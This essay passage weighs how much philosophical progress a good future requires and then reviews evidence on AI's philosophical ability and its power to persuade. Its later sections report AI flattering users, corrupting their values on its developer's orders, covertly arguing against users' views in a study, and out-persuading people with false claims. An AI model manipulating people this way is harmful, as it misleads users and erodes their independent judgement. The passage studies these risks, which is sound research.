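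### A fairly good future and a near-best one

How much philosophy humanity needs depends on how good a future people want. A commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* asked Dai whether hard philosophy was necessary for a pretty good future or only for the best possible one. Dai pointed to his posts on larger universes and on AI that corrupts people's values. People could have a pretty good future without learning to influence larger universes, but corrupted values could ruin even that future.

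The commenter agreed that the point about larger universes was a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but he didn't think it showed that a pretty good future requires a great deal of philosophical progress. Dai then asked about the problem of corrupted values, which he said he saw few ways to solve without much more philosophical progress. His argument is stronger if the goal is the best possible future than if it is a pretty good one. People might be able to protect their values well enough with laws, competing sources of advice and a ban on some kinds of persuasion, even if nobody had solved metaphilosophy.

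Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, quantifies the distinction. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90 percent of the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve, and mostly-great if it has at least 50 percent. They measure value by comparing gambles, so a future has half the value of the best one if a guarantee of it is as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

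This makes the thresholds much more demanding than they sound. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, on an Earth without war or environmental destruction. If that future is less than half as good as a near-best one, people should prefer a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction over a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit this is not intuitive. Someone who finds it absurd could take it as evidence against the moral views that imply it.

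In the introduction to the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) uses similar numbers to compare ensuring survival with improving the future. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and the future would have 10 percent of the best possible future's value if it does. Guaranteeing survival would add 20 percent of 10, or 2 percentage points of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 80 percent of 90, or 72 points, 36 times as much.

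The comparison changes a lot if people would do fairly well without further philosophy. If the future after survival would have 60 percent of the best possible value, guaranteeing survival would add 12 points and perfecting the future would add 32, less than three times as much. MacAskill says his own views are close to the original figures. But he isn't confident that improving the future should take priority over survival, because nobody knows how easy the future would be to improve.

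### How one error could lose most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is easy to lose most of the future's possible value because many things have to go right at once. They treat a future's value as the product of several factors, such as how many beings live in it, how good their lives are and whether people treat digital minds well. If a future scores 100 percent on nine factors and 10 percent on a tenth, its average score is 91 percent, but its value is only 10 percent of the maximum.

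Small errors also compound. A future that scores 90 percent on all ten factors has about 35 percent of the maximum value (0.9 to the tenth power). To reach 50 percent, it would need to score about 93 percent on every factor. With only five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, about one future in 1,300 would be mostly-great.

Wellbeing is one factor that people could get badly wrong without noticing. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains pleasant experiences, while objective-list theorists also count things like knowledge and friendship. Today the two groups give similar advice, because health, education and money usually help people get both pleasure and the other goods on the list. But a technologically advanced civilisation could fill its planets with beings that feel constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody, which a hedonist might consider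 close to perfect and an objective-list theorist might consider almost worthless. In the 2020 survey, 53 percent of philosophers favoured an objective-list theory, 13 percent favoured hedonism or a similar view, and 19 percent thought wellbeing consists in satisfying desires.

The calculation depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If the ten factors were added instead, the future with one score of 10 percent would have 91 percent of the maximum value. Multiplication makes sense for the number of lives and the value of each one, since a trillion worthless lives are worth nothing. It is less obviously right for other items on Forethought's list, such as a ban on one valuable kind of experience, because a civilisation could lose that experience and keep everything else.

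Some moral views are also easier to satisfy. If someone thinks the world gains little more once 100 billion people are flourishing, they may consider the common-sense utopia near-best already. But if value rises in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, a future confined to one solar system could have less than a billionth of the value of a flourishing galaxy. Forethought's essay concludes that easily satisfied views are surprisingly hard to specify, and that most plausible moral views make near-best futures rare. People who don't hold an easily satisfied view can still want a world that is merely wonderful, and achieving that would take far less philosophy than achieving a near-best one.

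### When trade can replace agreement

If only a few futures are near-best, people could still reach one by agreeing on the right values and acting on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect this even under reasonably good conditions. People with different moral views support many of the same policies today, but they have done very little moral reflection, and more of it could lead them to diverge. Similarly, two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Advanced technology would let people move much further from their current views, by changing their own minds or choosing advisers with different training.

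Moorhouse and MacAskill think partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future. Suppose one group owns 10 percent of all resources and values every galaxy equally. A second group owns the other 90 percent and cares almost entirely about the nearest 1 percent of space. The table scores each outcome from 0 to 100 by each group's own values, assuming the nearest region is worth 1 point to the first group and 99 to the second, and the rest of space is worth 99 to the first and 1 to the second.

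| Arrangement | Group that values all galaxies equally | Group that cares about nearby space |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its share of both regions | 10 | 90 |
| They trade near space for far space | 99 | 99 |

If the first group has the right values, the trade turns a future with 10 percent of the possible value into a near-best one, even though people with other values started with nine-tenths of the resources. Adelstein's proposal to leave the solar system to humans and the rest to AI relies on the same difference in what people want.

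Trade achieves much less when both groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Suppose supporters of the total view and the critical-level view each get half of the resources in the population example. The first group creates 50 billion lives at a welfare of 0.5, and the second creates 5 billion at a welfare of 3. On the total view, the result is worth 40 billion out of a possible 50 billion. On the critical-level view, it is worth −15 billion, which is worse than creating nobody. Moving resources from one kind of population to the other makes one group better off and the other worse off, so they could make a deal only if the critical-level group had something else to offer.

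Values without an upper limit make this problem more common. A group whose values have a limit may be nearly satisfied with a small part of space and trade the rest for little in return. If two groups always want more of the same thing, neither will have a surplus to trade. Trade also requires that the people with the right values own something, so it would do little good if one ruler who didn't share those values controlled everything.

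### How threats could undo the gains

A market in which people pay to prevent bad outcomes also rewards those who threaten to cause them. The critical-level group might offer its neighbours a galaxy in exchange for not creating 50 billion barely happy lives. Another group with no interest in creating such lives could then threaten to create them just to collect the payment. Threats to create suffering would be worse, and would work best against people who care about suffering no matter where it occurs or how much of it there is.

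If the victims refuse to give in, some groups may carry out their threats so that others will believe them in future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill roughly estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. Suppose people use 95 percent of all resources perfectly, and groups carrying out threats use the other 5 percent to create suffering. The future would then have 75 percent (95 − 20) of the best possible value with a weight of 4, but only 45 percent (95 − 50) with a weight of 10, which is below the threshold for a mostly-great future. At a weight of 10, using just over 9 percent of resources for suffering would cancel all the good done with the rest.

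A rule against such threats would have to be in force before people divided up the galaxies, because enforcing it afterwards could require a war between civilisations many light years apart. Before then, people would also have to settle the philosophical question of how to distinguish a threat from a sincere plan that others happen to hate.

According to Forethought's essay, MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent after seeing some of the arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 percent, after analysing them more closely. A tenfold change after a few years of work suggests that people still know very little about how much philosophy they need.

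### Findings that would change the time needed

Evidence that most moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes or simple reasoning errors would greatly shorten the period. People could correct those errors without a new method for philosophy, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI would be well suited to helping them. If people still disagreed after correcting them all, they might never agree. The time would then be better spent on rules for trade and protection against threats, which negotiators might finish in years or decades.

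Even then, the people who wanted the best outcome would have to know what to ask for. A group that is unsure whether the critical level is 0 or 1 can't tell whether to buy a galaxy and settle 100 billion barely happy people there, or pay its neighbours to leave that galaxy empty. Trade reduces the number of people who need the right answer, but someone still has to find it before the deal becomes permanent.

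How value depends on scale could be the most important single question to settle. If a larger civilisation is only slightly better than a common-sense utopia, people mainly need to avoid disasters and cruelty, and they already know a lot about both. If value grows with every additional galaxy and depends on many factors multiplied together, people may need centuries to get each factor nearly right. If van Inwagen is right that the big questions are beyond human intelligence, longer reflection with today's minds would not be enough, and people would also need decades to enhance their intelligence.

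## How good AI is at philosophy, and how anyone could tell

If the big questions are beyond human intelligence, or would take people centuries to answer, an AI that was good at philosophy would be extremely valuable, but people would also need to know that they had one. Researchers have tested language models on philosophy for several years, and much of the difficulty has been deciding what counts as a good result.

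### Early tests

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser gave GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, extra training on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. For each question, participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from among four of the model's, which were not selected for quality. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51 percent of the time, though the researchers had expected about 80 percent. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

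*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of language models in research, treats this kind of result as evidence that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, particularly for non-specialists. That overstates the result, because GPT-3 had learned to sound like Dennett on subjects he had written about for decades, and an answer can pass for his without containing a good argument.

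Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, asked 900 Americans to rate advice on dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. But companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a model could score well here by being good at pleasing readers.

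*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) separates two kinds of question. Some have an answer that every decision theorist accepts, such as what a particular theory recommends in a particular case. Others ask what someone should actually do, which decision theorists dispute. Models that did better on the agreed questions also tended to favour evidential decision theory, which treats a person's choice as evidence about what the predictor foresaw and so recommends taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Yet most decision theorists in the 2020 survey of philosophers would take both boxes. Scores on the agreed questions can't show whether the better models have noticed something these specialists missed, or have become better at the agreed questions and worse at the disputed ones.

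### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

People who disagree about a conclusion can still agree that a particular argument for it is bad. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test models on questions that have no known answer and no accepted method for finding one. The researchers collected 951 critiques of 442 short positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Human experts gave each critique an overall score and rated it from 0 to 1 on several scales, including whether it attacked a central part of the position, how strong the attack was and whether its claims were correct. Models then rated the same critiques.

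One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is mistaken because that premise only states what she believes.

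Two experts gave this critique an overall score of 0 and the third gave it 0.05. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, after explaining that the first premise committed a well-known fallacy. The researchers' main measure of error gives half its weight to the difference in overall scores and divides the rest among the other scales. In this case, compared with Emery Cooper's ratings, the error is

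0.5 × 0.9 (overall) + 0.2 × 0.9 (centrality times strength) + 0.1 × 1 (correctness) = 0.73

Opus 4's average error was 0.242. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best model in the test. Cooper rated almost every critique, so the researchers could compare how far GPT-5's ratings were from hers, on average, with how far other human experts' ratings were.

| Other expert | Critiques both people rated | Expert's average error | GPT-5's average error |
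|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were getting close to expert performance. Companies have released much stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the gap may have closed. But a model could also do quite well by recognising the style of the critiques rather than judging their quality, because most of the critiques that models wrote were weak and nearly all the long ones that the researchers wrote were strong.

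The experts also tested how closely they could agree. Four of them rated the same 52 critiques separately, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours with two others who had rated some of the critiques. Most of the large disagreements came from reading a text differently, and discussion reduced nearly all of them to 0.3 or less. The experts largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how convincing a thought experiment was. Experts might find it harder to agree in population ethics, which depends heavily on reactions to thought experiments. Philosophers with different training might also disagree more than this small group did.

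A test like this can show that a model judges arguments worse than the experts do. It is much less useful for showing that a model judges them better, because every departure from Cooper's ratings counts as an error, even when it corrects one of her mistakes.

Other recent benchmarks cover related skills. *ArgBench* (2026) compares five families of models on 46 existing tasks, from finding the claims in a text to writing new arguments. Larger models generally did better, but judging argument quality was the hardest skill for all the models. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes understanding a philosophy of law from applying it. Judges who read the same statutes and precedents can reach different decisions because they hold different views about what law is. A tester can check whether a model follows a given view consistently, even if nobody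 knows which view is right.

### What philosophers report

Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog in *Can AI do philosophy?*, ranks current models somewhere above most undergraduates and below PhD students at philosophy. Other philosophers who use them disagree about whether the models do philosophy at all.

As an experiment, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Goldstein, the philosopher who submitted it, says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he worked with Claude "the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student". He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. The journal banned such articles later the same month, after some public discussion, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. The episode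 shows that Claude can produce publishable philosophy under expert direction. It is much weaker evidence of how Claude would do alone, since Goldstein chose what to argue and caught the mistakes.

Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped to build the model of Dennett, still holds that human experts "think differently and better" than language models. In remarks in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), he points out that readers have little time and must choose what to read. The fact that an expert wrote a text is some evidence that its view is worth considering. The evidence is weaker if the expert only read and approved the text, because people easily accept an approximate word they would not have chosen themselves. One reader had always assumed that human authors who were hard to follow would be worth the effort, but felt no such confidence about a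 difficult passage from Claude.

Another philosopher replied that who wrote a paper matters much less once a top journal has published it. This assumes reviewers catch the errors. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, discusses a medical-ethics commentary with several false citations that apparently got past its reviewers, editors and readers. Anyone can check a citation in a few minutes, which is far easier than checking whether an argument is sound.

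Dan Kaufman argues in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) that enthusiasts have misunderstood philosophy. He says philosophers have disagreed about every significant question for millennia and will never build up a "pile of truths" for AI to add to. He sees philosophy as closer to literature, where it matters who is speaking. He also asks how software that can't feel or care about anything could help people understand beauty or obligation.

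One reader accepted that philosophers may never agree on the right theory of mind, but pointed out that they do learn which objections each theory faces and which versions fail. Much of this work is trying every objection against every version of a view, and the reader expected AI to become superhuman at it. This seems right for mapping a debate, but that skill would be less help to a government that has to choose between two populations, because somebody must still decide which objections are fatal.

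Adelstein considers a worry like Kaufman's, that an AI unable to feel pain might not see why pain is bad. He answers that models learn human intuitions from human writing, and that if moral thinking turns out to require consciousness, people should build conscious AI to do it. But how to treat conscious AI is itself one of the unsettled questions.

Users' reports also depend on which AI tools they have tried. MINT Lab's *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates* urges philosophers to try coding agents, programs that use a model to carry out whole projects on a computer, because chatbots no longer show well how AI is advancing. A philosopher who tried a chatbot last year may have a badly outdated impression.

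### Why mathematics is a poor guide

In July 2026, one philosopher in the discussion on Daily Nous asked whether people would refuse to read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because an AI had found it. He compared this to refusing to read an AI's convincing solution to the problem of consciousness. Four months later, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that the communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

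Nobody could have certified a solution to the problem of consciousness that way. A checker like Lean also makes it much easier to find a proof. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. In 5,000 attempts, it has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will pick out the attempt that worked. Now suppose the same model writes 5,000 philosophical arguments, of which five are sound, and an examiner recognises all the sound ones but also passes 5 percent of the unsound ones. About 255 arguments pass, and only about 2 percent of those are sound. Running the model longer doesn't raise that percentage, because it adds sound and unsound arguments in the same proportion.

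The same difference affects training. Developers can reward a model automatically whenever the checker accepts its proof, and repeat this millions of times. Philosophy has no such checker, so a person or another program has to rate the answers, and the model learns to produce whatever gets high ratings.

How well AI does ordinary research is probably a better guide to its ability in philosophy than how well it does mathematics, because research, like philosophy, involves deciding what matters. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, staff at the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie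 on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Epoch found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

Epoch drew the tasks from its own work, not from philosophy, and 82 percent is a high score. But the weaknesses would matter a lot in philosophy, where the aim is often to notice that everyone has been asking the wrong question. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI's progress in mathematics could make people too confident in its ability to do philosophy.

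### Whether philosophical skill will come by default

Optimists expect AI to become good at philosophy without much special effort. People evolved a general ability to reason and later applied it to philosophy, even though evolution didn't select them for right answers about free will. Adelstein thinks the training that produces superintelligence may also give AI a general ability that it can apply to philosophy. Models are also trained on most of the philosophy that people have put online, and developers can pay philosophers to rate their answers. Adelstein gives about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he expects AI to come closer to those answers than humans do.

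He also sees that this could fail, because careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs consistent with one another. An AI that started with the wrong intuitions would then reach conclusions that were consistent but wrong. The total view and the critical-level view, for example, are both consistent, so an AI can't use consistency to choose between them.

The tests give each side some support. When Cooper and colleagues ranked about forty models by how well they judged critiques, the order was close to what the models' general ability would suggest. GPT-5 had a ranking error of 0.080, GPT-3.5 had 0.158, and random answers had 0.173. So general progress does carry over to philosophy. But the "thinking" modes that had produced rapid gains in mathematics and coding made little difference. They reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to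 0.112, and both changes could be due to chance. The researchers guess that developers had trained these modes on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill didn't transfer. *ArgBench* reports that models judged arguments best when asked to reason step by step. The two results are compatible, since writing out the steps may help even if extra training in mathematics doesn't.

Dai thinks philosophy is a different kind of subject from those in which AI has done well. Mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics from a short list of axioms. Science has at least a theoretical ideal, Solomonoff induction, which is a rule for making predictions using every explanation a computer could express, with more weight given to the simpler ones. Philosophers have no comparable account of their own methods. Since people understand some of these fields much better than others, Dai would find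 it suspicious if the same training methods worked equally well for all of them.

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson defends nearly the opposite view. He thinks philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. On this view, theoretical physics may have more in common with philosophy than with laboratory work, and a machine that can do either physics or philosophy has a good chance of being able to do the other.

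Even if Williamson is right, philosophy could lag behind. Training depends on feedback, and philosophy provides less of it than theoretical physics. Companies also have less reason to pay for philosophical skill than for working software. That might change if philosophical problems began to delay their products, for example because ethical situations kept arising that the models' instructions didn't cover.

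Another optimistic argument is that people won't rely on AI for philosophy until it is good enough, just as they wouldn't employ a mathematician who couldn't do mathematics. This assumes people would notice bad philosophy as quickly as an employer notices bad mathematics, but someone who gets bad advice about population ethics may think it is profound.

### Being able to reason well and being inclined to

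Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it can do philosophy in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it actually does philosophy that way when it acts. An AI with only the capability might describe perfectly how thoughtful people would judge whether a new way of influencing voters is manipulative, but use a different standard when it influences voters itself.

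He expects sufficiently advanced AI to get the capability by default, because a system that is better than humans at everything will be better at this too, so he worries more about disposition. But timing still matters, because people will depend on much less advanced systems for safety research, and those systems may not have the capability yet unless somebody trains them for it.

Disposition may be especially hard to get right in ethics. Two alien species would probably develop similar ways of reasoning about whether a new technology was safe, because the technology would either fail or not, but they might develop different ways of extending moral ideas to new cases. Carlsmith suggests that human habits of moral reasoning could be quite specific to humans, in which case training AI on other subjects is less likely to produce them by accident.

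Feedback is also worse in philosophy than in other subjects that are hard to test. Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 today, but researchers can find out who is good at forecasting by grading predictions about next month. Philosophers have no equivalent test. They can observe that opinion has moved towards some moral view, but that doesn't show the view is right.

Tests of capability don't measure disposition. Excellent answers on an ethics exam show that a model can produce what the examiners want, but they don't show how it reasons outside the exam. People have to observe the model in real use or examine its internal workings to learn that.

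### Ways to train and grade an AI philosopher

Carlsmith suggests several things researchers could do now, including collecting excellent examples of human philosophical reasoning and training models on them. He particularly wants examples of people extending a principle to a new case when they have to act on it, because academic papers mostly contain broader theoretical arguments. A hospital committee deciding whether an unfamiliar treatment respects a patient's wishes might be a better example than a journal article about autonomy. He would also train models in related skills such as logic, law and forecasting. Training on examples alone can make a model only about as good at philosophy as the people who produced them.

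Expert grading might take it further, because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. But it is slow. Cooper and colleagues took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At ten minutes each, their 1,458 ratings would have taken about 240 hours, and a training run might need many thousands of times as many ratings. The graders also have to agree, and Dai objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. The discussions among Cooper's raters suggest that careful experts can reduce such disagreement a lot, at least if they have similar backgrounds and can spend a whole day discussing 52 critiques.

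Judging an answer can be as hard as finding it. To know that a chess move is best, a player may have to work out all the replies to it, which is as hard as choosing the move. Similarly, whether a philosophical argument succeeds can depend on objections nobody has thought of yet.

AI could help with the grading. Researchers working on scalable oversight are developing ways for people to supervise AI whose work they can't fully judge themselves, for example by having two models criticise each other's answers. Adelstein proposes a chain of AI examiners, with human philosophers grading the first generation. At every step, the graders would reward skill in reasoning, whether or not they liked the conclusion.

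This assumes that skill leads towards the truth. Adelstein admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilful, in which case a longer chain would only produce better arguments for both. A more immediate problem is that Epoch found that models prefer their own work, and a grader with that bias would favour successors that resemble it. In Cooper's project, the main rater checked most of her ratings on the shared set against those of the best AI judges. She found that seeing the AI's judgements added little beyond what she gained from rechecking her own work.

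Other methods study the reasoning instead of grading the result. Researchers could let a model reflect on its own principles in a contained setting, perhaps even modify itself, and see which principles it ends up with. If ten copies of the same model began with slightly different instructions and reached very different moral views, people would have good reason not to trust any of them. If they all reached the same view, that would show the process is stable, but the view could still be wrong.

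Researchers can also inspect how a model reached its answer. Opus 4's written reasoning about Aunt Dahlia shows roughly where it went wrong. It correctly identified the first premise as only describing a belief, but then treated the premise as introducing a moral claim anyway. The researchers regard this as a typical failure, a wrong conclusion reached without very careful reasoning. But a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer, so Carlsmith also wants tools that examine the model's internal workings.

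There is a philosophical case for assessing the process as well as the output. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues that people disagree about what ethical inquiry is and what it demands of the inquirer. If some of its value lies in how the inquirer thinks, nobody can assess AI-assisted ethics by its output alone. He concludes that philosophers should disclose how they used AI. This matters less to readers who only want to know whether the argument is sound, but they still have a practical reason to want the disclosure, because they can't reliably check the output.

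### Training AIs on different rules of reasoning

Adelstein thinks the most promising plan is one by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in how much weight they gave to intuitions about particular cases relative to general principles, how strongly they preferred simple theories, or how they applied evidence from the physical world to questions that no experiment can settle. The developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask philosophical questions of the AIs whose constitutions did best. They would have the most confidence in the answers on which those AIs agreed.

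The plan makes good use of checkable subjects and could expose bad habits such as overconfidence, but it can't distinguish between rules that differ only on ethics. Two AIs that assume thresholds of 0 and 1 in population ethics will make the same predictions about chemistry and next year's elections. Adelstein concedes that reaching the right answer in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

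Agreement among the AIs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they would probably learn from much the same human writing. Suppose five AIs each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, they will all be right about 17 percent of the time and all be wrong about 0.2 percent of the time, so a unanimous answer is almost 99 percent likely to be correct. Now suppose that on one question in five they all repeat the same assumption from their training data, which is also right 70 percent of the time. A unanimous answer is then only 82 percent likely to be correct. If they did this on every question, they would always agree and be wrong 30 percent of the time.

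Giving the AIs different rules of reasoning doesn't remove this problem, because they could all apply their rules to the same mistaken starting points. If developers had trained them on the literature of a slave-owning society, the AIs might have agreed that slavery was natural. Developers could also vary the training data, for instance by giving each AI the writings of a different civilisation. But every civilisation's writings come from people with the biases that all humans share, and an AI trained on a small part of human writing would know much less.

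### Proofs in ethics

Computers can check the part of moral philosophy that consists of proofs. Most of these proofs start from a few principles that sound reasonable and derive a conclusion that many people find unacceptable. For example, a version of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit uses three such principles.

1. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, leaves the world at least as good as before.
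2. If two populations are the same size and one has more total welfare, equally shared, that one is better.
3. If A is better than B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is better than C.

Suppose a world has 10 billion people at a welfare of 3, for a total of 30 billion. Adding 90 billion people at a welfare of 0.2 raises the total by 18 billion, to 48 billion. By the first principle, this larger world is at least as good as the original. Another world has 100 billion people who all have a welfare of 0.5, for a total of 50 billion. By the second principle, it is better than the unequal world. By the third principle, it is also better than the original world of 10 billion excellent lives.

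A program like Lean could confirm in moments that the conclusion follows. That wouldn't show that a government should create the 100 billion people, because anyone who dislikes the conclusion can reject a principle instead. Supporters of the critical-level view reject the first principle. On their view, with a threshold of 1, the 90 billion extra lives are worth 90 billion × (0.2 − 1), or −72 billion. The proof is progress because it shows exactly which principle they have to give up, but they and their opponents still need another way to decide whether that principle is true.

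Computers have already found new results of this kind. Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, took 20 principles about how to rank sets of options and had a program search for inconsistent combinations. It found 84 impossibility theorems, some of them new. An AI could do the same for population ethics on a much larger scale, and people could trust the logic of every result even if they didn't trust the AI.

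The hard part of finding new impossibility proofs in ethics is choosing principles that lead somewhere interesting. In one informal trial, a writer asked Claude for such proofs in three separate sessions. The first showed that being uncertain between moral theories doesn't avoid a well-known impossibility result, which the writer thought somewhat interesting but fairly obvious. In the second, the result followed entirely from a single definition. The third was a special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen had published in 1970. Claude noticed the weaknesses in the last two without being asked. Another person who works on formal philosophy had found models surprisingly bad at it, even at the parts that look like mathematics, and suggested that this may be because the text they learn from contains little bad mathematics but an enormous amount of bad philosophy.

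Models have improved very quickly at proofs, so a new trial might go much better. Someone would still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what people mean. Lean would accept the population proof whether "welfare" meant pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. But a person might accept the first principle under one of these meanings and reject it under another.

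## Whether AI help would inform people or merely persuade them

Even if an AI found the right threshold in population ethics, people would still have to understand the answer and decide whether to believe it. They would learn something if they weighed the argument for it and found it convincing. But if they accepted the answer only because a capable machine recommended it, they might have accepted the opposite one just as easily.

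In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) looked for this kind of deference. They gave participants AI advice on everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others, supported by good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. In another experiment, participants who had just seen the AI give poor, off-topic advice followed its recommendations as readily as those who had seen it do well. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer by whether it seems good enough. That may protect them from nonsense, but less so from wrong arguments in population ethics, which seldom look absurd.

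### How AI could corrupt people's values

The value corruption that worries Dai could be deliberate, because some people would profit from it. A company that rents out millions of AI workers, for example, would save a lot of money if the public decided that such systems can't suffer, and it could instruct its chatbot to favour that view. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was hard to miss, but users might not notice a chatbot that mentioned some arguments more often than others.

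Corruption could also happen without anyone intending it. A model that learns to please people may flatter them, and one that selects whatever each user finds most convincing will give different users different arguments. A supporter of the total view and a supporter of the critical-level view could each conclude that the AI had confirmed their theory. Both would then have less reason to keep thinking and would find it harder to agree on what to do with a galaxy.

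### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with unusually persuasive people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

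| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

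AI's advantage seems to come mostly from quantity. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims they read barely correlated with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

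An AI could probably persuade people of a false moral theory this way, as well as a true one. Most philosophical disputes have many considerations on each side, and few people could examine 37 of them in 15 minutes.

### Hidden persuasion and open argument

These participants had agreed to sit through a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The study recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose assistant. For some, the assistant quietly argued for eight weeks against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

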